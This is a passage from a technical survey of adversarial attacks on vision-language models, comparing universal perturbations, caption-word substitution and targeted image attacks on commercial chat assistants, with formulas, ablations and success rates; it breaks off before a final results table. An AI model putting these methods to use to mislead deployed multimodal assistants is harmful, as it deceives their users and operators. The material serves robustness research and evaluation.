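The absence of VLAttack from the comparison probably doesn't make HQA-VLAttack's retrieval results look much better. In Zhang, Bai and Huang's transfer tests from CLIP-ViT, VLAttack scored below SGA on every victim model when both attacks changed image and text. VLAttack was designed for cases where the surrogate is the victim's parent model, and none of the retrieval tests in the HQA-VLAttack paper use such a surrogate.

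SA-AET is a more serious omission. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) developed it as a transfer attack on the same kind of model in *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack*. In one of Ren and colleagues' later comparisons with ALBEF as the surrogate, SA-AET succeeded in 43.31% of image-to-text cases and DRA in 37.18%. With CLIP-CNN as the surrogate, the two were about equal, at 14.23% and 15.21%. DRA was therefore not always the strongest available baseline. HQA-VLAttack's lead would likely be smaller against SA-AET, at least when ALBEF is the surrogate, but a six-point difference wouldn't close the 23-point gap on TCL.

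### The GPT-4o and Claude examples

Liu and colleagues also sent altered images to two commercial assistants, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the prompt "Describe this image", and a figure shows cases in which the assistants gave wrong descriptions. These examples make it plausible that the perturbations sometimes carry over to much larger models that the attacker can't inspect. Liu and colleagues selected the examples to illustrate successful attacks, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. An assistant can also misdescribe an ordinary photograph, so a wrong answer counts as evidence only if the same assistant describes the clean version correctly.

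## Universal perturbations: one change for every input

All the methods described so far start a new search for every image. An attacker using a universal perturbation searches only once. They learn a single pattern of pixel changes from a set of example images, then add it to any picture, including ones outside that set. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). At least seven universal attacks on vision-language models appeared between 2023 and 2026, from AdvCLIP, a patch designed for CLIP, to one by Ye, Li and colleagues cited in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026).

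The table compares the two objectives. L is a loss, computed on the surrogate, that grows as image vᵢ and caption tᵢ match less closely.

| | Per-input attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | max L(vᵢ + δᵢ, tᵢ), solved separately for each i | max Σᵢ L(vᵢ + δ, tᵢ), solved once |
| Budget | ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε |
| Work for each new image | A full PGD search | One addition |

A universal perturbation is harder to find than a per-input one because it can't depend on what a particular image shows. A per-input attack on the photograph of the woman mending a bicycle can weaken the outline of the wheel, but the same pixels in the next photograph may show a lake. Changes that help the attack on some images and hurt it on others cancel when summed across the images, leaving a pattern that misleads the surrogate whatever image it is added to.

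This probably explains the larger budgets. The three attacks examined below let each pixel value change by up to 12/255, six times SGA's usual limit. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, measured how a universal attack's success rate depends on its budget. With full access to CLIP-ViT, their attack succeeded in 93.35% of image-to-text cases at 12/255 but only 56.53% at 4/255, the smallest budget they tried.

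### ETU: making every part of the pattern work

ETU changes only the image. Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*, presented it at SIGIR, an information retrieval conference, a year before they published MAA. Its basic loss resembles Co-Attack's image step, summed over a dataset:

L₁ = Σᵢ [ ℓ( f_I(vᵢ + δ), f_I(vᵢ) ) + ℓ( f_I(vᵢ + δ), f_T(tᵢ) ) ]

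Here ℓ is the KL divergence. The attacker maximises L₁ plus two further terms that should keep the pattern from overfitting the surrogate:

- L₂ has the same form as L₁, but replaces δ with a randomly cropped piece of it, enlarged to the size of the whole image. Each piece then has to do damage by itself, so the attack relies less on particular combinations of regions.
- L₃ adds such pieces to mixed images. The attacker blends two enlarged crops of one photograph, then combines 80% of the result with 20% of another photograph. Zhang and colleagues call this ScMix.

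Adding L₂ and then L₃ improved transfer from CLIP-ViT, the surrogate, to CLIP-CNN, the victim. On Flickr30K, the attack succeeded in 35.89% of image-to-text cases with L₁ alone, 37.29% with L₁ and L₂, and 52.49% with all three. On CLIP-ViT itself, the full attack did slightly worse than L₁ alone (88.47% against 92.02%), as expected if it overfits less.

ETU transfers much less well between different kinds of model. Its attacks built on CLIP-ViT succeeded in 13.14% of cases on ALBEF and 18.55% on TCL. Those built on ALBEF succeeded in 32.98% of cases on TCL and 10.06% on CLIP-ViT. SGA's images alone, also built on ALBEF but with a sixth of the pixel budget, scored 21.18% on TCL and 10.92% on CLIP-ViT.

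Zhang and colleagues also learned and tested the pattern on the same data, the datasets' test sets, so their Flickr30K results don't show that it works on new images. Their MSCOCO results do, because there they tested the pattern learned from Flickr30K. It succeeded in 72.01% of cases when transferred from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN and 32.43% from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF. These rates are higher than on Flickr30K, but most attacks succeed more often on MSCOCO, so the difference doesn't mean that the pattern works better on unfamiliar images.

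### C-PGC: a generator for the image and the word

*One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) attacks both the image and the caption, changing each pixel value by up to 12/255 and one word per caption. Its method, C-PGC, trains a neural network to generate the perturbation instead of adjusting the pixels directly. The researchers used 30,000 images and their captions from each dataset's training set, which doesn't overlap with the test set.

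The generator turns a small block of fixed random noise into a perturbation the size of an image. During training it also receives the embedding of the image's captions, so its output can vary from one step to the next. The published algorithm returns the perturbation from the last training step, and the attacker uses it for every image.

The main loss uses a set of matching captions, T, and a set of unrelated ones, U. With s(v, t) = exp(cos( f_I(v), f_T(t) ) / 0.1), and leaving out the resized copies of the image, it is

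L = log [ Σ s(v + δ, t) over T / ( Σ s(v + δ, t) over T + Σ s(v + δ, t) over U ) ]

Minimising L pushes the image away from its own captions and pulls it towards the unrelated ones, much as HQA-VLAttack did later. To choose U, the attacker draws a random batch of captions and keeps those furthest from the clean image. A second loss moves the altered image away from the original.

Fang and colleagues ran a comparison that is missing from the HQA-VLAttack ablations. They kept the second loss but replaced the main one with two simpler ones that only push matched pairs apart. When transferred from ALBEF to TCL, these versions had success rates of 36.13% and 48.76%, compared with 62.11% for the full attack. On CLIP-ViT, the rates were 42.23% and 41.50%, compared with 43.10%. The pull towards unrelated captions thus seems to help a lot when the victim resembles the surrogate, but hardly at all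 on CLIP-ViT.

For the text, a second generator produces an adversarial embedding, and the attacker takes the matching word from the vocabulary. One word learned on ALBEF was "luckily". The attacker uses the same word in every caption, replacing whichever word's absence changes that caption's embedding most, as in the VLP version of BERT-Attack.

### HRA: looking ahead along the search

In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) returned to adjusting the pixels directly, with the same budgets as C-PGC. They argue that a generator can overfit its training data, and that the final word may not match the embedding the generator learned.

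The HRA method changes how each PGD step chooses its direction. Like ordinary momentum, it uses earlier gradients, but it also takes a few trial steps ahead and averages the gradients there. It combines the current gradient with the previous one, weighted 0.9, and the look-ahead average, weighted 0.1. This is meant to avoid a direction that helps only at the current point. Without this look-ahead momentum, transfer from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN fell from 77.39% to 66.67%.

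HRA finds its universal word in the training captions:

1. Mask each word in each caption and measure how far the surrogate's embedding moves. Keep the most influential words as candidates.
2. Insert the candidates into other captions and measure how much each one shifts the meaning there.
3. Use the word with the largest total effect.

The attacker then puts this word in place of either the most important word of each caption or a random one.

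### The same pairs compared

All results in the table are image-to-text success rates at rank 1 on Flickr30K. The SGA column comes from Gao and colleagues' tests at 8/255, the nearest budget they reported. C-PGC has two columns because Zhang and colleagues' rerun gave very different results from the original paper. Every attack except ETU also changes one word, and HRA replaces the most important word.

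| Surrogate → victim | SGA, per input, 8/255 | ETU, 12/255 | C-PGC, original, 12/255 | C-PGC, rerun, 12/255 | HRA, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 87.88% | 32.98% | 62.11% | 43.94% | 65.12% |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 36.69% | 10.06% | 43.10% | 29.69% | 40.98% |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 53.26% | 52.49% | 66.06% | 59.13% | 77.39% |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 22.42% | 13.14% | 23.23% | 25.23% | 40.98% |
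| CLIP-ViT → TCL | 25.08% | 18.55% | 25.05% | 43.84% | 52.37% |

HRA beats both the original and the rerun C-PGC results when CLIP-ViT is the surrogate. When ALBEF is the surrogate, its lead holds only against the rerun results. Against the original results, HRA is three points ahead on TCL but two points behind on CLIP-ViT.

The difference may come from the training data. Zhang and colleagues name Flickr30K as the training set and list 100 iterations, which in their pseudocode are passes over the data. Without the look-ahead steps, learning took 229 seconds on one GPU. Covering 30,000 images 100 times in that time would require about 13,000 gradient computations a second, which isn't realistic for this model. They probably used a much smaller set, perhaps the test images again, as with ETU. If they also trained C-PGC on that set, that could have weakened the rerun.

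Their table of baselines also has at least one copying error. Its results for a gradient-aggregation attack computed on ALBEF match in all 14 columns those for a reduced version of ETU in the 2024 paper.

Image captioning tests the effect of the image change alone. Universal perturbations computed on ALBEF lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 131.38 to 109.34 with ETU and to 108.19 with HRA. HQA-VLAttack, a per-input attack, lowered it from 133.3 to 104.6 with a pixel budget of only 2/255. In this comparison, ETU and HRA used six times that budget and lowered the score slightly less. C-PGC again has two results, 92.5 in the original paper and 112.69 in the rerun.

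### How much the word contributes

CLIP-ViT is the surrogate in all three rows. SGA is a per-input attack and can adapt to each image, but it transferred to ALBEF and TCL far less well than HRA did. HRA's ablations suggest that the universal word is a large part of the reason.

| Victim | Image change only | Word change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-CNN | 65.52% | 41.63% | 77.39% |
| ALBEF | 20.33% | 22.73% | 40.98% |
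| TCL | 24.34% | 35.30% | 52.37% |

In text-to-image retrieval on ALBEF, the word alone succeeded in 57.95% of cases and the image alone in 21.23%.

The universal word even does better than words chosen separately for each caption. BERT-Attack, also limited to one word, succeeded in only 9.59% of image-to-text cases when transferred from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF. One likely reason is that BERT suggests words that fit the sentence, while a universal word doesn't have to fit. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the word is "biennial", and one altered caption begins "a man in a chefs uniform biennial a large skillet". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that readers can notice such a change, even though it stays within the one-word limit.

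In the same example, the captions the victim wrongly retrieves also contain "biennial", so the attack altered other captions in the gallery too. If each caption loses its most informative word, retrieval should get worse whatever word replaces it. A test with a neutral word in the same position would show how much the choice of word matters, but neither C-PGC's nor HRA's ablations include such a test.

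Two of Fang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice may matter little on CLIP. When they trained C-PGC with a much weaker loss, it succeeded in only 12.02% of cases on ALBEF, its own surrogate, but in 37.32% on CLIP-ViT, not far below the full attack's 43.10%. When they smoothed the altered images as a defence, by averaging neighbouring pixels, the success rate fell from 62.11% to 29.61% on TCL but was still 42.98% on CLIP-ViT. Most of C-PGC's success on CLIP-ViT therefore seems to come from removing an important word, not from the learned image pattern.

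### What the attacker saves and still needs

A universal attack does nearly all its computation in advance. Adding the finished pattern to an image takes no gradient computations, whereas SGA needs 50 for each image. This would suit an attacker who has a very large number of images or has to alter them as they arrive.

A universal perturbation saves computation overall only if it is used on enough images. Yang and colleagues found that C-PGC took an average of 134 hours to train on Flickr30K with one A100 GPU. If a per-input attack took one second per image, it could process about 483,000 images in that time. Yang and colleagues' own method, DO-UAP, adjusts the pattern directly and took 5.8 hours, long enough for the per-input attack to process about 21,000 images. HRA took 553 seconds with two look-ahead steps, though on a different GPU and probably with far fewer training images.

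DO-UAP may give up some transferability for its speed. Its main retrieval results match or beat C-PGC's, but they are for patterns tested on the same model used to produce them. For visual grounding, both papers report transfer from ALBEF to TCL. DO-UAP lowered TCL's accuracy on the RefCOCO+ validation set from 59.6% to 56.7%, while C-PGC lowered it to 43.6%.

The text change still requires computation for each caption, because the attacker has to run the surrogate's text encoder once for every word to find the most important one. HRA can skip this step by replacing a random word, but its success rate when transferring from ALBEF to TCL then drops from 65.12% to 55.85%.

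The attacker also needs a surrogate and a set of image-caption pairs, but the pairs don't have to come from the victim's dataset. C-PGC, transferred from ALBEF to TCL, succeeded in 81.46% of image-to-text cases on MSCOCO after learning from Flickr30K, compared with 82.49% after learning from MSCOCO. The set may not need to be large either. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) describes universal patches and whole-image patterns learned from 1,000 images per dataset.

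Access to the victim's captions is harder to get, and having only the image change halves HRA's success rate from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF.

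## SimVLA: testing whether the usual pipeline is needed

In HRA's tests on ALBEF and TCL, replacing one word did more damage than changing the whole image. Ren and colleagues, who published a transfer attack called SimVLA (Simple Vision-Language Attack) in July 2026, think that per-input attacks have neglected the caption too. Since SGA, many researchers have kept its three steps (change the captions, change the image, change the captions again) and added more elaborate image searches and loss functions. Ren and colleagues designed SimVLA to fix a fault they see in each step, and they argue that the three fixes make the attack both simpler and more successful.

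### Three faults and the evidence for them

In SGA's first step, the attacker picks the word to replace by its effect on the caption's embedding, without using the picture. But a word can matter a lot to the sentence and very little to its match with the photograph. SimVLA compares each masked caption with the image instead:

w* = argmax KL( f̄_I(v), f_T(t without w) ), over all words w in the caption

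Here f̄_I(v) is the average embedding of four copies of the image with random noise added.

The second step pushes the image away from everything in the altered captions, including things the picture doesn't show. Ren and colleagues give the example of a photo of a dog with a ball, captioned "a dog plays with a ball under the guidance of owner". If the owner isn't visible, pushing the image away from "owner" wastes part of the allowed pixel change. SimVLA therefore deletes the least relevant word from each altered caption before computing the adversarial image, but the caption the attacker submits keeps that word.

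SGA's third step picks a new word by comparing the caption with the altered image. That image comes entirely from the surrogate, so the new word may overfit the surrogate as well. SimVLA leaves this step out.

Ren and colleagues undid one change at a time. The table gives the resulting image-to-text success rates at rank 1 on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate.

| Version | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | TCL |
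|---|---|---|---|
| Full SimVLA | 52.52% | 56.69% | 63.65% |
| Word chosen from the text alone | 41.60% | 50.18% | 60.85% |
| Irrelevant words kept | 51.49% | 57.18% | 63.54% |
| Third step kept | 45.77% | 51.78% | 62.65% |
| Plain PGD for the image | 50.67% | 55.09% | 59.43% |
| SGA | 32.39% | 35.12% | 45.84% |

Using the image to choose the word helps most on the CLIP models, where it adds about 11 and 7 points. On TCL, it adds less than 3.

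Deleting irrelevant words hardly matters, since keeping them changes the rates by about a point at most and slightly improves the attack on CLIP-CNN. Ren and colleagues nevertheless call the deletion necessary. As further support, they show that two surrogates pick the same word to delete in 35% to 56% of captions, compared with 9% for random choice. That agreement may come largely from words like "a" and "the", which add little for any model, and it doesn't show that deleting them helps the attack.

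The evidence against the third step is mixed. With SGA, the step lowered the average image-text similarity on ALBEF, as intended, but made the attack transfer less well, which is consistent with overfitting. Removing the step raised SGA's success rate by almost eight points on CLIP-CNN. It raised DRA's by three points on CLIP-CNN but lowered it by one on TCL. SA-AET, the strongest of the older attacks in these tests, did slightly worse on average without the step (36.9% against 37.2% across all the reported measures), although Ren and colleagues write that all three methods benefited on average from removing it.

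The way each method chooses its final word could explain the difference. SGA uses only the altered image, while DRA and SA-AET also use the clean one and give it the most weight. When Jia and colleagues raised the clean image's weight in SA-AET from 0.2 to 0.6, the success rate on CLIP-ViT rose from about 52% to 55%. The problem therefore seems to come more from relying on the altered image than from repeating the text attack.

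These ablations leave much of SimVLA's lead on TCL unexplained. With plain PGD and text-only word choice, SimVLA is very similar to SGA without its third step, but it scores 55.74% on TCL, compared with 46.68% for the reduced SGA. One remaining difference is that SimVLA uses noisy copies where SGA uses resized ones, and Ren and colleagues didn't test this separately.

### SimVLA beside SGA

| Stage | SGA | SimVLA |
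|---|---|---|
| Pick a word | The one whose absence changes the caption's embedding most | The one whose absence leaves the caption least like the image |
| Replace it | Take the BERT candidate least similar to the clean image | Take the BERT candidate least similar to the average of the noisy copies |
| Prepare the captions as targets | Use them as they are | Delete the least relevant word from each |
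| Change the image | PGD on five resized copies | A momentum-based search on four noisy copies |
| Change the captions again | Yes, using the altered image | No |

SimVLA still uses all of an image's correct captions and lowers their cosine similarity to the image, as SGA does. Its image search, MIM-PGIA, comes from earlier work on image classifiers. It looks for an image whose neighbours also have a high loss:

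max over v′ of [ min L(u), over images u near v′ ]

An image on a broad plateau of high loss should be more likely than one on a narrow peak to keep working on a victim whose loss differs slightly from the surrogate's. Finding the lowest nearby loss exactly would take many extra gradient computations, so MIM-PGIA estimates where it lies from the two previous gradients. This search adds two to four points over plain PGD, but it isn't the main reason for SimVLA's lead, since SimVLA with plain PGD still beats SA-AET with MIM-PGIA on all 12 measures that Ren and colleagues report.

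### What the headline gain compares

According to its abstract, SimVLA improves rank-1 transfer on Flickr30K by 8.01% to 14.71%. These are percentage-point gains over SA-AET in image-to-text retrieval, across all 12 pairings of ALBEF, TCL, CLIP-ViT and CLIP-CNN as surrogate and victim. The smallest gain is from CLIP-ViT to TCL, and the largest is from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT. The gains in text-to-image retrieval are similar, ranging from 8.60 to 14.83 points.

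SA-AET extends DRA in two ways. It draws its blends from the part of DRA's triangle nearest the clean image, whereas DRA mostly uses blends close to the current altered image. It also projects the image and text embeddings onto directions found in a sample of captions, to remove image information unrelated to text. Jia and colleagues used 40% of the test captions as this sample. In their tests at 8/255, adding the projection to DRA raised its success rates by three to four points.

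Ren and colleagues ran SA-AET at a pixel budget of 2/255 with its default settings, which Jia and colleagues had chosen using a budget four times as large. SA-AET might do somewhat better if tuned for the smaller budget.

Ren and colleagues neither test nor cite HQA-VLAttack, which had appeared at NeurIPS 2025. The table sets HQA-VLAttack's published results beside theirs. The comparison is reasonable because both papers limit attacks to an image perturbation of 2/255 and one changed word, and their SGA results on these pairs differ by less than two points.

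| Surrogate → victim | SA-AET | SimVLA | HQA-VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 54.69% | 63.65% | 73.02% |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 37.81% | 52.52% | 52.15% |
| ALBEF → CLIP-CNN | 45.40% | 56.69% | 59.64% |
| TCL → ALBEF | 55.53% | 63.86% | 62.88% |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 45.85% | 55.56% | 74.07% |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 13.87% | 22.00% | 25.13% |
| CLIP-ViT → TCL | 15.17% | 23.18% | 24.66% |

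SimVLA beats HQA-VLAttack on two of these pairs, by at most one point, and trails it on five, by up to 18.5 points, so it wasn't the strongest published attack in this setting.

Ren and colleagues also describe the three faults as "previously overlooked", which is only partly true. In HQA-VLAttack, Liu and colleagues already chose the word change by how much it affected the match between text and image. Neither HQA-VLAttack nor MAA attacks the text a second time.

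### Time and memory

Ren and colleagues measured the cost of attacking the 1,000 images in the Flickr30K test set, with ALBEF as the surrogate.

| Attack | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 3,213 s | 7,180 MiB |
| DRA | 6,238 s | 7,292 MiB |
| SA-AET | 8,040 s | 9,737 MiB |
| SimVLA | 2,873 s | 4,504 MiB |

The abstract's "35.73% of the time and 46.26% of the max VRAM" is again relative to SA-AET. Ren and colleagues ran SA-AET on an L40S graphics card and everything else on an older RTX 3090. The L40S is generally faster, so the time ratio probably understates SimVLA's speed advantage.

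SimVLA uses 37% less memory than SGA but takes only 11% less time. Most of the time difference between SimVLA and SA-AET therefore comes from what DRA and SA-AET added to SGA. Very little of it comes from dropping the third step, since removing that step from SA-AET saved only 285 of its 8,040 seconds.

### DeBias-Attack: correcting the direction of each step

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, also tried to reduce dependence on the surrogate. Their method, DeBias-Attack, appeared in June 2026, a month before SimVLA. It still alternates between image and caption but corrects the direction in which each step moves the image.

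Yu and colleagues first computed perturbations on a surrogate model, CLIP-ViT, from three kinds of picture: real photographs, random noise, and the average of all the images in the dataset, which is an unrecognisable blur. They then added all the perturbations to real photographs. The ones computed from noise or the blur lost more of their strength on ALBEF and TCL than those computed from photographs, but held up better on CLIP-CNN. Because noise and the blur have almost no picture content, perturbations computed from them mostly reflect what the surrogate happens to react to. The researchers call this surrogate-specific bias.

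DeBias-Attack estimates the bias and removes most of it during the search. Each of its eight iterations runs as follows.

1. Update a main perturbation on the photograph, pushing it away from the current caption.
2. Update a reference perturbation on the blurred average image with a little fresh noise added. An extra loss term keeps it from copying the main perturbation.
3. Add each perturbation to the photograph separately and compute the surrogate's gradients, g_m for the main one and g_r for the reference.
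4. Remove most of the part of g_m that points the same way as g_r.
5. Add the result to the gradient of a third perturbation, the one the attacker will submit, and move that perturbation one step in the direction of the sum.
6. Choose a new replacement word that matches both the clean and the altered image poorly. The word's position in the caption stays fixed.

The correction in step 4 is

d = g_m − β · c · g_r, with c = max(g_m · g_r, 0) / ‖g_r‖²

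and β = 0.9. Take an image with only two pixel values, where g_m is (1, 4) and g_r is (3, 1). Then c is 0.7 and d is (−0.89, 3.37). If the third perturbation's own gradient is (0.5, 4), the sum is (−0.39, 7.37), so the first value moves down and the second up. Without the correction, both would have moved up.

The table shows image-to-text success rates on Flickr30K with a pixel budget of 8/255, four times the budget in Ren and colleagues' main tests. GLEAM is a 2025 attack that transforms both the whole image and smaller regions of it.

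| Surrogate → victim | SA-AET | GLEAM | DeBias-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same type** | | | |
| ALBEF → TCL | 96.20% | 96.27% | 97.68% |
| TCL → ALBEF | 98.73% | 98.17% | 93.43% |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 71.33% | 79.25% | 83.01% |
| **Fused to aligned** | | | |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 55.84% | 66.92% | 70.06% |
| TCL → CLIP-ViT | 56.03% | 66.11% | 68.10% |
| **Aligned to fused** | | | |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 36.40% | 51.83% | 61.52% |
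| CLIP-ViT → TCL | 39.05% | 50.32% | 65.02% |
| CLIP-CNN → TCL | 27.10% | 36.12% | 59.11% |

DeBias-Attack improves most on transfer from CLIP to the fused models, where earlier attacks had been weakest. From ALBEF or TCL to CLIP-ViT, it beats GLEAM by only two to three points, and from TCL to ALBEF it does worse than both older attacks. The main table's 97.68% from ALBEF to TCL is doubtful because the ablation tables give 91.89% for what appears to be the same attack, while the CLIP figures match exactly. If the lower number is right, DeBias-Attack does worse than SA-AET in both directions between ALBEF and TCL.

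That would fit the theory of Yu and colleagues, who show that, to a first approximation, the correction helps when the victim's gradient points against the reference gradient and can hurt when the two point the same way. Similar models probably share some of the bias, so removing it also removes something that works on the victim. With ALBEF as the surrogate, raising β from 0 (no correction) to 0.9 increased the success rate on CLIP-ViT from 56.93% to 70.06% but lowered it on TCL from 93.26% to 91.89%.

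Seven to ten points may be a better estimate of the gain on CLIP-ViT than 13. The rate was 66.47% at β = 0.8 and 63.93% at β = 1.0, so the peak at 0.9 may partly be luck. Yu and colleagues also tuned β on the victim models, as Gao and colleagues did with DRA.

### Which earlier components matter

SimVLA's success shows that an attack doesn't need DRA's or SA-AET's extra machinery to beat them at 2/255. Ren and colleagues' test of removing the third step also gives a clearer picture of what DRA contributed. Without that step, SGA and DRA perform almost identically:

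| Third step removed | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 35.71% | 42.82% | 46.68% |
| DRA | 36.56% | 42.70% | 47.10% |
| SA-AET | 38.18% | 44.17% | 53.00% |

DRA's blended images add less than a point. Almost all of its advantage over SGA on the CLIP models at this budget came from bringing the clean image back into the last caption step. SA-AET's additions, however, seem to help on TCL, where it still leads by six points.

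More elaborate image searches matter more when the pixel budget is larger. When attacks are transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, SimVLA's lead over SA-AET shrinks from 14.71 points at 2/255 to 8.10 at 8/255 and 0.90 at 16/255. From ALBEF to TCL at 8/255, SimVLA scores 82.82%, while Yu and colleagues report 87.42% for SGA and 96.20% for SA-AET. These figures come from two papers, but Gao and colleagues got nearly the same result for SGA. A likely reason for the gap is that SimVLA doesn't resize the image, since resizing was SGA's most valuable component on TCL.

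It is less clear whether pulling the image towards unmatched captions helps. Ren and colleagues tried two losses of this kind in preliminary experiments and found that they mostly improved white-box results. HQA-VLAttack, which uses such a loss, beats SimVLA by the most when transferring from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN and from ALBEF to TCL, both pairs of similar models. This fits Fang and colleagues' ablation of C-PGC, where pulling towards unmatched captions helped mainly when the victim resembled the surrogate.

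The evidence that word choice matters is strongest on CLIP. Halving SimVLA's pixel budget to 1/255 lowers its success rate by 17 points on TCL but only five on CLIP-ViT, while allowing a second word raises its CLIP-ViT rate from 52.52% to 69.33%. SimVLA also succeeds in 64.60% of cases on TeCoA and 52.20% on FARE, two versions of CLIP trained to withstand pixel changes.

However, SimVLA is designed to replace the word that most strongly links the caption to the picture. In "A woman repairs a bicycle outside a shop", that word is probably "bicycle", and most replacements would make the caption false.

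## Attacks on commercial multimodal assistants

SimVLA and most of the other retrieval attacks owe much of their success to changing a word in the caption. An attacker who puts an altered photograph where someone else's chat assistant will read it usually controls only the picture, because the user writes the question. The attack also has to change the assistant's answer, because there is no gallery of captions where it could lower the correct one's rank.

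Some attacks only try to make the description wrong. A harder aim is a particular false description, which the attacker chooses by picking a target image. Let v be the photograph, u the target image and f_I a surrogate's image encoder. A targeted attack looks for the change δ that achieves

max cos( f_I(v + δ), f_I(u) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

If v shows the woman mending a bicycle and u shows a boy throwing a stone into a lake, the attack succeeds only if the assistant describes the boy. A description of a man on a horse would count as a failure, whereas any wrong description counted as a success in HQA-VLAttack's examples on GPT-4o and Claude. Each pixel value can usually change by at most 16/255, the same limit as in VLAttack.

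### Scoring free text

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) score targeted attacks in nearly the same way. The assistant describes both the altered image and the target image, and a second model, the judge, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues use GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge and count a score above 0.3 as a success. Yuan and colleagues use GPT-4o and require a score above 0.5.

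Success rates from the two papers can't go into one ranking because their thresholds differ. When Yuan and colleagues ran one of the strongest attacks on GPT-5.4, the average similarity was 0.369, which would pass the first threshold and fail the second.

Zhao and colleagues also count how many human-written keywords for the target image appear in the assistant's answer. If the keywords are "boy", "stone" and "lake", the answer "A boy stands beside a lake" matches two of three. It passes their two looser thresholds (a quarter and a half of the keywords) but fails the strictest, which requires all of them. Attacks that almost never succeed by the judge's rating still pass the loosest threshold in about 14% of cases, presumably by chance.

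*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) scores attacks that accept any wrong description by giving a judging model the clean image and the assistant's description of the altered one. The judge outputs yes or no for whether the description could reasonably fit the clean image. On 100 examples, pairs of judging models gave the same answer 84% to 98% of the time, so the score is fairly repeatable, although all the judges could make the same mistakes.

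### From AttackVLM to M-Attack

AttackVLM (2023) established the targeted approach. It ran the search above on CLIP and BLIP, and found that matching a target image worked better than matching a target text. It then refined the resulting image by querying the victim model. An assistant returns no scores, but an attacker can compute one by measuring how close each answer is to the target description. Comparing the scores for many slightly different copies of the image gives a rough estimate of how to change the pixels. Zhang and colleagues object that this takes many queries and risks detection.

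Chain of Attack (2025) relies on transfer from a surrogate model and uses a captioning model's descriptions to guide the search for an adversarial image. According to Zhang and colleagues, it still assumes that the surrogate's image encoder resembles the victim's.

Image matching with one surrogate model rarely works against current assistants. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, AttackVLM succeeded in at most 3% of cases on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whichever of three CLIP encoders they used as the surrogate.

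M-Attack (2025) compares parts of images and uses several surrogates at once. At each step, the attacker takes a random crop of the altered photograph v′ and a random crop of the target image u, and moves the first towards the second:

max, averaged over surrogates j, of cos( fⱼ(crop of v′), fⱼ(crop of u) )

Matching regions should carry over more of the target image's detail than matching whole images. M-Attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases on GPT-4o, then a flagship commercial model.

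### Why overlapping crops disagree

Zhao and colleagues found that in M-Attack, the gradients of successive steps had a cosine similarity of almost zero on the region their crops shared, although one would expect gradients from overlapping crops to push the shared pixels in similar directions. Even when they held the target crop fixed, the similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap dropped under 80%.

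The paper gives two reasons why gradients differ between crops. First, vision transformers divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so even a small shift of the crop changes the gradient, a problem MAA also tried to counter. The gradients of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, stayed consistent when crops overlapped heavily. Second, cropping the target image changes the goal of the attack, since one crop may show a boy and the next only water.

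M-Attack-V2, their revised attack, makes four changes:

- It averages the gradients from ten crops of the photograph at each step.
- It crops the target only slightly, and adds two similar pictures from MSCOCO as secondary targets.
- It adds momentum.
- It uses four CLIP encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels.

The case for averaging is simple. Write the gradient from crop k as μ + ξₖ, where μ is the part common to all crops and ξₖ is specific to one. Averaging K crops leaves μ intact. If the specific parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is at most

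σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K.

Averaging over ten uncorrelated crops cuts the variance to a tenth of its single-crop value, σ². If the correlation between crops, ρ, is 0.1, ten crops reduce the variance to 0.19σ² and a hundred reduce it to about 0.11σ², so most of the reduction comes from the first ten. On GPT-6 Astra, increasing the number of crops from five to 40 raised the success rate from 62% to 70%.

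M-Attack-V2 also raised the similarity between successive gradients to about 0.2, which averaging alone could explain. If two single-crop gradients have a similarity of c and the parts specific to each crop are uncorrelated, averages of ten such gradients have a similarity of 10c/(1 + 9c), which equals 0.2 when c is 0.024. A value that small would look like zero on a graph, so the gradients in M-Attack probably already shared a direction, hidden by a lot of noise.

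The extra crops also require more computation. Zhao and colleagues show that M-Attack-V2 does better after 100 steps than M-Attack does after 500. But with ten crops per step, those 100 steps involve 1,000 crop gradients, twice as many as M-Attack's 500. They report a 9% increase in running time, but for a version with two crops.

### Results on 2026 assistants

The October 2026 version of the paper tests six commercial assistants. The table gives success rates based on the judge's rating, with the 0.3 threshold. The budget is 16/255 unless the column gives another value, and a dash means the paper reports no result.

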